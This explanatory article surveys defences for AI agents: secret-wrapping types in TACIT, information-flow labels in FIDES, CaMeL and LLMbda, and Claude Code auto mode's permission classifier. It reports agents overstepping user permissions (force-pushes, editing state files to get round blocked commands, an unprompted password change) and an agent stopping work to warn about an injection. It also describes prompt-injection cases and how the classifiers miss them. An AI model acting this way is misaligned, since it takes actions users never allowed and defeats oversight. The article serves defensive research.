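
The model behind the agent usually runs on another company's servers, so that company receives whatever the agent reads. TACIT treats the company as untrusted and sends the program's output through two channels, one to the agent and a secure one to the user. When a program prints a wrapped value, the agent receives only the text `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the actual contents. Ordinary values look the same on both channels.

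The protection lasts for a whole conversation. In an example from Odersky and colleagues, an agent prints a summary of a secret contract in one turn, and in the next the user asks how long the summary is. The agent can write a program that counts the characters without reading either the contract or the summary. The user sees the number, and the agent again gets only the placeholder.

An agent can easily count the characters in text it can't see, but summarizing that text is harder. For work that needs a language model, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the operator trusts, and TACIT wraps the answer. The second model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a contract could distort the summary but couldn't make that model send anything.

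### Secrets, customers and code repairs

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and internal documents. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, then added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or falsely claimed authority to see them. They ran the resulting 131 trials twice for each model, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

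| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with no leak, using the wrapper | 131 of 131 (100%) | 131 of 131 (100%) |
| Trials with no leak, using plain text | 129 of 131 (98.5%) | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |
| Ordinary tasks done correctly, using the wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks done correctly, using plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet resisted every injection but revealed secrets in response to two of the 11 direct requests. MiniMax revealed them in response to eight, and three injections succeeded against it. Neither model got worse at its tasks with the wrapper. Sonnet improved considerably, but this may be because of the test's limits on time and turns, which it often exceeded without the wrapper. Without the wrapper, it also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

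The compiler rejects a leaking program regardless of which model wrote it, and this is a better reason to trust the wrapper than the perfect score. Even if the 131 trials were independent, finding no leaks in them would be compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%. The test also counted only secrets that appeared in the agent's output, so deleting a file would not have lowered an agent's score.

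Agents can evidently write the restricted Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the improvement to more structured results and the compiler's error messages. No model had to retry more than 7.93% of its programs. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

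They also adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. Here the wrapper mostly had the opposite purpose, hiding emails, reviews and web pages from the agent so that any instructions in them couldn't reach it. Two models faced 963 attacks each, and only one attack counted as a success. In that case, the user had asked for a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a success.

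The agents completed 40% to 69% of the tasks, depending on the model and domain. CaMeL, a system that tracks data instead of code, scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 29 points for office work.

It is also unclear how much the types restricted the agents' actions in this version. The agent's instructions include a warning that side effects inside a function passed to `map` run immediately, although such a function shouldn't have any. The published signatures for sending money and email also don't include a capability. The results are good evidence for keeping untrusted text away from an agent, but they may not show that the compiler controlled its payments.

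### Time as a signal

A pure function still takes time to run. If it takes longer with one secret than with another, an agent that can tell when it finished learns something about the secret, and repeated calls could reveal more. Odersky and colleagues exclude this timing leak from their guarantee, along with whether a function finishes at all. Joe-E likewise set no limits on processor use.

TACIT's optional time limit stops the agent from waiting forever, but it doesn't close the timing channel, because an error after 60 seconds also reveals that the function was slow. Returning every result after the same delay would reveal less, but every step would then take as long as the slowest one. The shop owner can probably ignore the problem, since an agent is unlikely to encode the price of a part in its running time by accident. The problem matters more when the agent may be hostile and the secret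 is short and valuable, such as a password.

### A cache that its author marked safe

Some useful library code, such as a cache, breaks the rules of safe mode without doing anything its callers can see. Both Odersky and colleagues and the Scala documentation use a cache as their example. A version for the shop's prices might look like this:

```scala
@assumeSafe
class PriceCache(f: Price -> Text) {
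  @untrackedCaptures
  private val table = HashMap[Price, Text]()
  def lookup(price: Price): Text =
    if !table.contains(price) then table(price) = f(price)
    table(price)
}
```

The compiler would normally reject the class because it writes to the table, but the mark `@assumeSafe` makes the compiler accept it. The programmer is then responsible for checking that the table holds only results of earlier calls and that `f` always returns the same result for the same input, both of which are true here.

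Now suppose a colleague adds one line to the class to help with debugging:

```scala
def size = table.size
```

The agent looks up the price 4.20, so the table has one entry. It then uses the same cache inside `map` on a secret price, which the compiler allows because it treats the class as trusted. Afterwards the agent reads the table's size from outside the wrapper. The size is still one if the secret price is 4.20, and two if it is anything else. No line in the agent's program writes a secret anywhere, so the compiler reports no error.

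This is the same flaw as the `leak` function in the 2006 work on observational purity, and the same repair works. Whoever marks a class as safe has to check every method that can reach the hidden table, and recheck them after each change. Even the original class has an observable side effect, because it returns a stored result faster than a new one.

The Scala documentation also uses the mark for human approval. In its example, a `CheckedMailer` object shows the user an email and sends it only if they agree. The agent can reach the mail system only through this object, so it can't send an email without approval. But the outlined code declares no capability for sending mail, so the compiler might treat a function that calls `CheckedMailer` as pure. Only the user's refusal would then stop a secret from being emailed out. Declaring a mail capability would keep such calls out of `map`.

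### Commands and models outside the language

The compiler can't check a program written in another language. If TACIT lets the agent run an external command, the guarantee for that command is only as good as the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues suggest allowing specific safe ones, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt` is a build tool like `make`, so an agent that can edit the project's build files can choose what `sbt` does. The command therefore also needs a sandbox. Pure functions can't run commands, so the functions passed to `map` don't have this problem.

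In TACIT's library, asking the trusted second model a question requires no capability, and in the AgentDojo version the agent could do so inside `map`. This is reasonable if the model runs on the owner's machine and keeps no record of the request. But the documentation allows any service that follows OpenAI's interface, including one on the internet. With such a service, a step that the compiler treats as pure sends the secret to another company. The types can't detect this, so the operator has to make sure the second model is as private as the program requires.

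The operator also has to choose which files are secret. By default, TACIT wraps common locations for passwords and keys, but it treats a file called `costs.txt` as ordinary text unless the owner adds it to the list.

Newer versions can send wrapped data to a permitted host, for example so that an agent can log in to a service without seeing the password. This makes the optional list of hosts much more important because, according to the documentation, the agent's own program determines where the secret may go if the operator sets no list.

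### Which steps can run without approval?

A harness can treat a step as internal if the compiler has checked in safe mode that the step holds no capabilities, and if the library code it uses is trustworthy. Such a step passes the skip test for any time limit and any observer who can't measure how long the step takes.

Saving a note fails the test once later steps count, and the compiler can tell the two cases apart because writing the note requires a capability. For the shop owner's agent, a harness could use the types like this:

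| Step | What the step holds | Can it run without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the profit on a part from the secret costs | Nothing | Yes |
| Summarize a secret contract with the second model | Nothing | Yes, if that model is private |
| Write the new price in the project folder | Access to that folder | Only if the owner accepts what later steps and other programs may do with it |
| Run the project's tests | Permission to run a command | Only in a sandbox |
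| Reply to the supplier | Access to the mailbox | No, unless the owner has approved this message |

The first two rows cover a lot of an agent's work, including reading prices out of text, comparing documents and preparing drafts, but only if the results stay wrapped or inside the program. If the agent reads an ordinary result, the company hosting its model receives it too, so an owner who counts that company as an observer should treat printing as external.

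A pure step can also be wrong. If it reads 4.20 as 42.0, the error has no effect until a later step uses the figure. The harness can therefore safely let the calculation run, but the mistake may still end up in a message to the supplier.

### Using a permitted capability badly

The compiler checks whether the agent may use a capability, but it has no information about what the owner wants the capability used for. Odersky and colleagues exclude the correctness of the agent's work from their goals. An agent with access to the price list can fill it with wrong prices, and the programs that do so will still compile.

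Secret files have the same problem. According to the later documentation, the wrapper "protects confidentiality, not integrity". An agent can wrap any text and write it over a secret file, including the file that controls who may log in to the machine. The operator can prevent this by making secret files read-only for the agent, but writing is allowed by default.

Narrower capabilities limit the damage. In the AgentDojo version, `sendMoney` takes the recipient as text, so the agent can pay anyone it can name, much as `cp` can open any file. Joe-E's example of a purse, an object that holds a fixed amount of money, is a better model for payments. Code that holds a purse can spend what is in it but can't create more. If the owner gave the agent a purse with 5 euros in it, no mistake or prompt injection could cost more than 5 euros.

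The agent could still spend the 5 euros on the wrong part. A capability that only allows replies to one supplier stops the agent from writing to anyone else, but the agent can still use it to accept a price of 42 euros. Somebody has to check the message to prevent that.

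## Can tracking where data flows decide which actions need approval?

An agent with a capability to email the supplier can send the supplier any message, including one that reveals what the shop pays its other suppliers. A harness needs a record of where the contents came from to distinguish that message from a harmless one. Information-flow tracking provides this record by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label along as programs copy, combine and act on the data.

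### Labels and their order

In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed giving security labels an order. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, a tutorial on computer security, still started from her axioms. Writing ℓ(*x*) for the label of *x* and ⊑ for "may flow to", data may move from *x* to *y* only if

$$\ell(x) \sqsubseteq \ell(y)$$

If data is labeled either public or secret, with public ⊑ secret, a program may copy public data into a secret file but not secret data into a public file. When the program combines data *x* and *y*, the result gets the join of their labels, ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). This is the least restrictive label that covers both, so anything made partly from secret data is also secret.

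A label can also list the people who may read the data. Suppose the owner and the bookkeeper may read the shop's cost sheet, and the owner and the supplier may read the supplier's message. Only the owner may read a text based on both, because the join keeps only the readers on both lists.

A second kind of label records trust, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required. A price list becomes untrusted if even one figure comes from an unknown website. Agents need the first kind of label to guard against leaks and the second to guard against prompt injection.

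### Direct and indirect flows

Suppose the most that the owner will pay for a part is a secret called `limit`, and `reply` is public because the supplier will read it. Here are two ways to leak the secret:

```
direct     reply := "Our limit is " + limit

indirect   reply := "We accept"
           if price > limit then reply := "Too expensive"
```

The first copies the secret into the reply. The second stores only one of two harmless sentences, but the supplier learns whether the price is above the limit. If the limit could be any of 1,024 amounts, ten answers are enough to find it.

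Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine published a typing rule in 1996 that catches both. In the form that is now usual, a compiler accepts the assignment *x* := *e* only if

$$pc \sqcup \ell(e) \sqsubseteq \ell(x)$$

where *pc*, short for program counter, is the join of the labels of all the conditions that decided whether this line would run. In words, a variable must be at least as secret as the value it receives and as every condition that led to the assignment. The direct flow fails because ℓ(*e*) is secret. The indirect flow fails because *pc* is secret, although the sentence itself is public.

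Dorothy and Peter Denning described a compile-time check with the same aim in their 1977 paper, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. Volpano, Smith and Irvine added a proof that every program their rules accept has a property called noninterference.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined noninterference in 1982. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would change nothing that the second group sees:

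$$\text{view}(w) = \text{view}(\text{purge}(w))$$

Here *w* is the sequence of everyone's commands, and purge deletes the first group's commands from it. The skip test for internal actions is very similar, but it removes one action instead of a group's commands.

For programs, researchers usually state the property in terms of data:

$$s_1 =_{\text{public}} s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_1) =_{\text{public}} P(s_2)$$

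In words, if the program *P* runs twice with the same public data but different secrets, the public results must be the same. The indirect flow above fails this test because, at a price of 4.20, a secret limit of 4.60 produces "We accept" and one of 4.00 produces "Too expensive". The property that matters for prompt injection replaces "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted", so changing an untrusted text must not change anything the program treats as trusted.

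### A note inherits what the model has read

A compiler can trace which variables affect a line of code. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, in which any word of the input might influence any word of the output. The safe rule is therefore that the output carries the labels of all the messages the model has read:

$$\ell(\text{output}) = \ell(m_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(m_n)$$

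Suppose the agent reads the supplier's message and the cost sheet, then saves a note that says only "accept". The note is labeled untrusted, because the message was, and readable only by the owner. If a later session reads the note before writing an email, the email inherits both labels. The agent can save the note without approval because the labels still apply when a later step tries to send something.

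This works only if the harness stores the label with the note and the model can't change it. Bhattarai and Vu require a trusted component outside the model to attach such labels. A label written into the text itself would be useless, since an attacker can write the same words.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyzes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, whose saved memories were not labelled as trusted or untrusted. Text from an untrusted document or website got into those memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. With labels, the saved text would have stayed marked as untrusted in every later session, and the harness could have blocked any outgoing requests it caused.

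### Two questions for each action

Once data is labeled, an approval gate can check whether the data may go to the recipient and whether the agent chose the action based on trusted data, rather than whether the tool is external.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turned each question into a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call the policies "permitted flow" and "trusted action":

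- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data is on its list of readers.
- **Trusted action:** the model chose the tool, and any arguments that matter, while it had read only trusted data.

Tools with serious consequences must satisfy the second policy. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two, and calls without serious consequences always go through. Here is how this would work for the shop owner's agent:

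| Proposed action | What the model had read | Trusted action? | Permitted flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email an acceptance to the supplier | The owner's request | Yes | Not needed | Runs |
| Ask the supplier about their message | The request and the message | No | Yes | Runs |
| Send the supplier a comparison of costs | The request, the message and the cost sheet | No | No | Needs approval |
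| Delete last year's price lists | The owner's request | Yes | No recipient | Runs |
| Delete last year's price lists | The request and the message | No | No recipient | Needs approval |

The last two rows contain the same action, and so would be the same under any rule based on the tool alone.

Tracking data flows distinguishes two kinds of approval. If the recipient isn't on the data's list of readers, the owner's approval is a declassification, a decision to release the data to that recipient. Approval is an endorsement if untrusted text influenced the choice of action, because the owner is deciding to trust that influence. A harness could show the owner which kind of approval is needed.

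Letting a message through when it satisfies either policy can let mistakes through. If the owner asks the agent to send the costs to the bookkeeper and the model picks the supplier's address by mistake, the message still goes out because the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues reason that a release chosen in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That is true of the owner's request, but not necessarily of the model's reading of it. Requiring both policies would catch the mistake, but it would also catch many releases that the owner wanted.

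### How FIDES hides text from its planner

Under these rules, once an agent reads one untrusted email, it needs approval for every serious action. Costa and colleagues built FIDES to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. Microsoft (2026) includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

For the request to reply to the supplier and note the new price, FIDES would work roughly like this:

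1. The planning model reads the owner's request and calls `read_inbox`.
2. A wrapper around the tool labels each field of the result. It labels the body of the message as untrusted.
3. Showing the body to the planning model would make the conversation untrusted. The harness therefore stores the body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to find the price in that variable. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.
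5. The planning model calls `send_email` with the supplier's address and the name of the second variable. The harness fills in the price and checks the policy before the tool runs.

Only the owner's request influenced the choice of tool and recipient. A policy can require both to be trusted and still allow an untrusted price in the email body. An injection in the message could make the quarantined model return the wrong price, but it couldn't redirect the email.

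Some tasks depend on what a message contains, such as "create a calendar event if anyone asks for a meeting". The planning model can inspect the variable that holds the message, but this makes the conversation untrusted. Costa and colleagues therefore let it get a yes or no answer from the quarantined model, and add the answer's type to the answer's label. A policy might accept an untrusted yes or no, which contains at most one bit of information, but refuse untrusted text of any length.

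A one-bit answer can still matter a great deal. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release. Limiting the answer to yes or no prevents the source from inserting instructions, but it doesn't establish that the source has the authority to approve the release.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They left out the restriction on answer types, which most of the tasks didn't need. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, after they excluded cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

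The advantage of FIDES is therefore that it completes more tasks with the checks on. Averaged over AgentDojo's four suites, the ordinary planner completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1 as the planning model, FIDES was ahead by 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks consist of reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids.

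### How CaMeL commits to a program first

CaMeL also tracks where data comes from, but it separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. Its planning model writes a whole program from the user's request and never reads what the tools return. For the shop, the program might be:

```
msg   = read_inbox("supplier")
price = ask_quarantined("What is the new price?", msg)
write_price(price)
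send_email("supplier", "We accept " + price)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value depends on. Here, `price` depends on `msg`, so it is untrusted, and the email inherits that label. The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in the message can't add a payment, because the planning model wrote the whole program before anything read the message.

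In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a program for that task. Fixing the program in advance is generally enough to stop these attacks.

In one exception, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the program carried out whatever instructions the file contained. The planning model never read the attacker's text, but that text still determined which action the program took. Isolating the planner therefore doesn't remove the need for labels.

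With policy checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished, but it also completed far fewer tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed the banking tasks in 32 of 48 attempts without the checks and in 18 with them.

### A calculus for labelled conversations

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, when a program branched on a secret, CaMeL updated labels only on the branch that ran, although a skipped branch can reveal just as much. Stopping the program whenever a secret condition would change public data fixes this. Second, CaMeL's interpreter ran inside an ordinary retry loop that had no labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each retry could reveal another bit. Moving the loop into the language that tracks labels fixes this.

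They designed LLMbda, a small programming language, to close such gaps by construction. In LLMbda, the conversation with the model has its own label. Sending a message raises that label to cover the message, and any code in the model's reply runs under the raised label. The command `fork` starts a side conversation, and `clear` empties the current conversation and drops the label it had built up. With these two commands, a programmer can quarantine a model in a few lines of code, and the model's answer keeps its label when the side conversation ends.

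Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by a model. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs. Because models choose their words partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer sees. It also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues limit the resulting leak:

$$\Delta \le \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

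Here Δ is the statistical distance between what an observer sees with one secret and with another, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that each run never finishes. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 2%, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most two percentage points between the two secrets.

A second theorem covers endorsement, which means marking untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement can weaken a program's protection against injection, but it can't release a secret.

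Garby and colleagues wrote Randori, an agent in LLMbda that first practices its program on simulated tools, so errors caused by untrusted data can't influence the program it finally uses. Using GPT-5.2 with enforcement on, Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. The attempts covered only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide.

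Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Randori's planning model may write endorsements, which mark data as trusted, into its program before any outside data arrives. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the program endorsed the file's contents, which the attacker had replaced. The labels block this attack if the program has no endorsements, but when Garby and colleagues tested two models that way, the models completed 30 and 26 of 48 task attempts, down from 36 and 31.

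A person could make such endorsements instead. The shop owner would probably want to see an account number taken from a file before the agent sends money to it, but this check helps only if the owner notices when the number is wrong.

### Counting the approvals that remain

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to systems like FIDES. Those tests counted a task as failed if a policy blocked it, and compared the results with those of agents that had no such limits. In practice, a blocked action can go to a person for approval, so Kolluri and colleagues measure how many approvals each agent needs.

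For one run τ of a task, let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls that fail the policy check. The first measure, which they call HITL load (HITL stands for "human in the loop"), adds these up over the tasks the agent completed:

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i\,\text{completed}} v(\tau_i)$$

The second, TCR@*k*, is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task. For *n* tasks,

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

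TCR@0 is thus the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone.

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planning model the policy rule for each tool and the label of its own conversation. Before reading a variable's contents, the model has to call a planning tool, explain why it needs them and list the actions it expects to take afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving actions. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a serious action. The agent would need ten approvals after reading the email, unless the user endorsed the email first, in which case it would need only that endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

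Here are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The ordinary agent asks for approval before every action with serious consequences, and the other agents ask only when a policy check fails.

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with any number of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
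| Ordinary agent with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

This works out to about one approval for every 11 tasks Prudentia completed, compared with three for every four tasks the ordinary agent completed.

Prudentia's improvement over FIDES depends on the model. With the smaller o3-mini, Prudentia needed 16.4 approvals and FIDES needed 18.8. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 and FIDES only 7.8, and FIDES also completed more tasks without any approval. However, this measure leaves out approvals in unfinished tasks, which favors agents that give up, and FIDES completed fewer tasks overall with GPT-4o (56.3% against 61.4%).

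On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, whereas between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the model and site. These tasks are the easiest kind for this approach, because the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

With GPT-4o, Prudentia also cost four to ten times as much per AgentDojo task as the ordinary labelled agent, though never more than about 6 cents on average. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

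Instead of using human participants in these tests, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every blocked action in a harmless task and refuse every harmful one. The assumption matters most for endorsement. If the email in the to-do example contained a hidden eleventh item, one careless approval would let the agent carry out all eleven, while separate approvals would give the owner another chance to notice it.

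### Labels that only rise

Joining labels can make them more restrictive but never less. Within a morning, an agent may read one secret file and one email from a stranger. Everything it writes from then on is labeled secret and untrusted, even a routine reminder. Because of this buildup, which researchers call label creep, almost every message the agent sends needs approval.

The stricter gate that Waghmare and Sufi replayed was a crude version of such a system, with a single label for "has read data" that was never removed once applied. It added few approval requests only because the simple rule already required approval for every write.

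Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how label creep spreads among several agents, without using a language model. Each task consisted of up to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and the simulation assigned the calls to agents at random. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

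The layout of the connections between agents affected how many calls came under the label. In a mesh, where every agent can contact every other, data goes straight to the agent that needs it. In a star, data passes through a central agent, which picks up the label and passes it on with everything it sends afterwards. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star put about 5 percentage points more calls under the label than the best possible layout did. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring 3, while the mesh matched the best possible layout. Across nine layouts, those with a larger share of the possible connections tended to lose less work (correlation −0.96).

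Dividing the work among more agents also helped, because each has its own memory. But the number of connections to monitor grows from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Giving the sensitive tools only to particular agents reduced the spread in every layout. The shop might have one agent read the cost sheet and another write to suppliers.

Even the ideal layout left many calls under the label, because some tasks need the sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to declassify data. Their model never removes a label, which makes the problem as severe as possible, and they have not yet tested real agents.

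A less drastic approach is to find out which inputs affected the model's output. Costa and colleagues identify the messages that influenced a model's answer, then have the model answer again with only those messages. The new answer is about as useful and may have a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or changing inputs and measuring how the agent's actions change, but treats reliable tracking through a model as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the simplest remedy for the shop is to start a new conversation for each task.

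### Who sets the labels?

The proofs and policies assume correct labels, which somebody has to supply. AgentDojo came without labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but the owner of a real mailbox can't label fields this way because they don't know in advance where an attack will appear.

Some labels are easy to derive. The people who may read an email are its sender and recipients, and a mail server can often confirm that the sender's address is genuine. But a confirmed address shows only where a message came from, so if someone has broken into a supplier's account, a harness that trusts messages from that address will also trust the intruder's messages.

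Labels also depend on accurate tool descriptions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool might start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments. The harness would then check the list of readers against the wrong recipients. Inaccurate read-only hints cause a similar failure, which labels don't prevent.

Missing labels are also a risk, because LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a source, its data goes unprotected without any warning. The Model Context Protocol's hints default to the cautious value instead. A harness that labels real mailboxes and files should probably do the same, although this would make label creep worse.

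### Signals, silence and deletion

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It tracks data the agent copies into a message or file, but not what outsiders can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Suppose the agent checks a rival's catalogue only when the shop's profit on a part is low, and the harness allows those requests. The rival can then learn something about the profit from its own server log.

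Costa and colleagues deliberately left out such flows because preventing them would mean banning almost every externally visible tool call after the agent had read a secret. An ordinary business can probably tolerate the leak, since an outsider would need many observations to learn much. Their guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

Labels also don't help when the agent fails to send a message it should have sent. If an untrusted message convinces the agent that it has already answered the supplier, the agent proposes no action for the policies to check.

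Labels also can't detect mistakes a model makes without being attacked. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In some runs, FIDES's planning model decided from the amount alone that a payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The model had read only trusted data, so the policy allowed the change. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method can replace human approval as a defense against attacks, but not against a model that misunderstands its task.

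Deletion is the clearest case of harm that data-flow tracking can miss. If the owner asks the agent to tidy the project folder and it deletes the only copy of the price list, no data has gone to anyone and only the owner's request influenced the action. The deletion therefore breaks neither the policy on where data may go nor the policy on what may influence an action. Labels would stop the deletion if a supplier's message had prompted it, but not if the model misread the owner's request. To prevent that, the approval gate has to check what the command would do to the folder.

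## Should a gate judge what a command says or what it does?

A gate can estimate what a command would do to the project folder by reading the command, or it can run the command somewhere safe and check the result. Most gates in use today read the command.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that reads. In auto mode, Claude Code gets approval from a model instead of the user, but many tool calls don't need it:

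- **Tools that can't change anything**, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- **Edits inside the project folder** also run at once. This saves time, and the user can review the edits later in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
- **Everything else** goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes to files outside the project.

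The classifier works in two stages. The first, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a quick yes or no. If it flags a call, the second reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or tool results, which could contain instructions hidden in a web page or file. But this also means the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

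Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier should judge the script. It can do this because the agent's tool calls include the script's text. If the script was already in the project, the classifier may get only its name.

The rule for project edits treats actions inside the project folder as internal and those outside it as external. The classifier makes a similar distinction when it checks where data is going. By default, it treats only the current code repository as trusted, but users can add other places, such as their company's cloud storage.

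### What auto mode missed in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action that the gate stops, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through.

| | False positives in 10,000 ordinary calls | False negatives in 52 real overeager actions | False negatives in 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
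| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary calls came from Anthropic's employees. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic collected these from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

The second stage makes auto mode usable by reducing the number of harmless calls stopped from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. But it also more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through, to 17%. That figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

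In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. One user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history in a shared repository. More information about the effect would not have helped, because the classifier had already identified it correctly. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

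### Edits that never reach the classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that had a clear purpose but left open how far the agent could go. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project, so they ran without reaching the classifier.

Overall, auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Missing the edits explains only part of this, because the classifier also let through 70.3% of the harmful actions it did judge. It stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately tested ambiguous requests that left permission unclear, and Anthropic also found most of its misses in such cases.

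The result was worst for cleanup tasks, where 92.9% of harmful actions got through. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the files that record a system's state. No attacker was involved, and the agents were only looking for another way to finish the task. A gate on commands can't catch this, because the agent never issues the command it checks for.

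Reviewing edits in version control helps more with source code than with settings and state files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Git doesn't track files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. A review may also come too late if another program acts on the edited file first. A reasonable fix would be to send edits of settings and state files to the classifier and keep letting edits to ordinary source code through.

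### Auto mode by late 2026

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, after tests in which it stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

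Some of the improvements give the classifier facts it can't get from a command's text. Before the agent pushes code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, so the same push can pass or fail depending on where it goes. Before a Git command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier receives the repository's current status.

Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This rule avoids the main cause of the earlier misses, because the classifier no longer has to decide whether the user consented.

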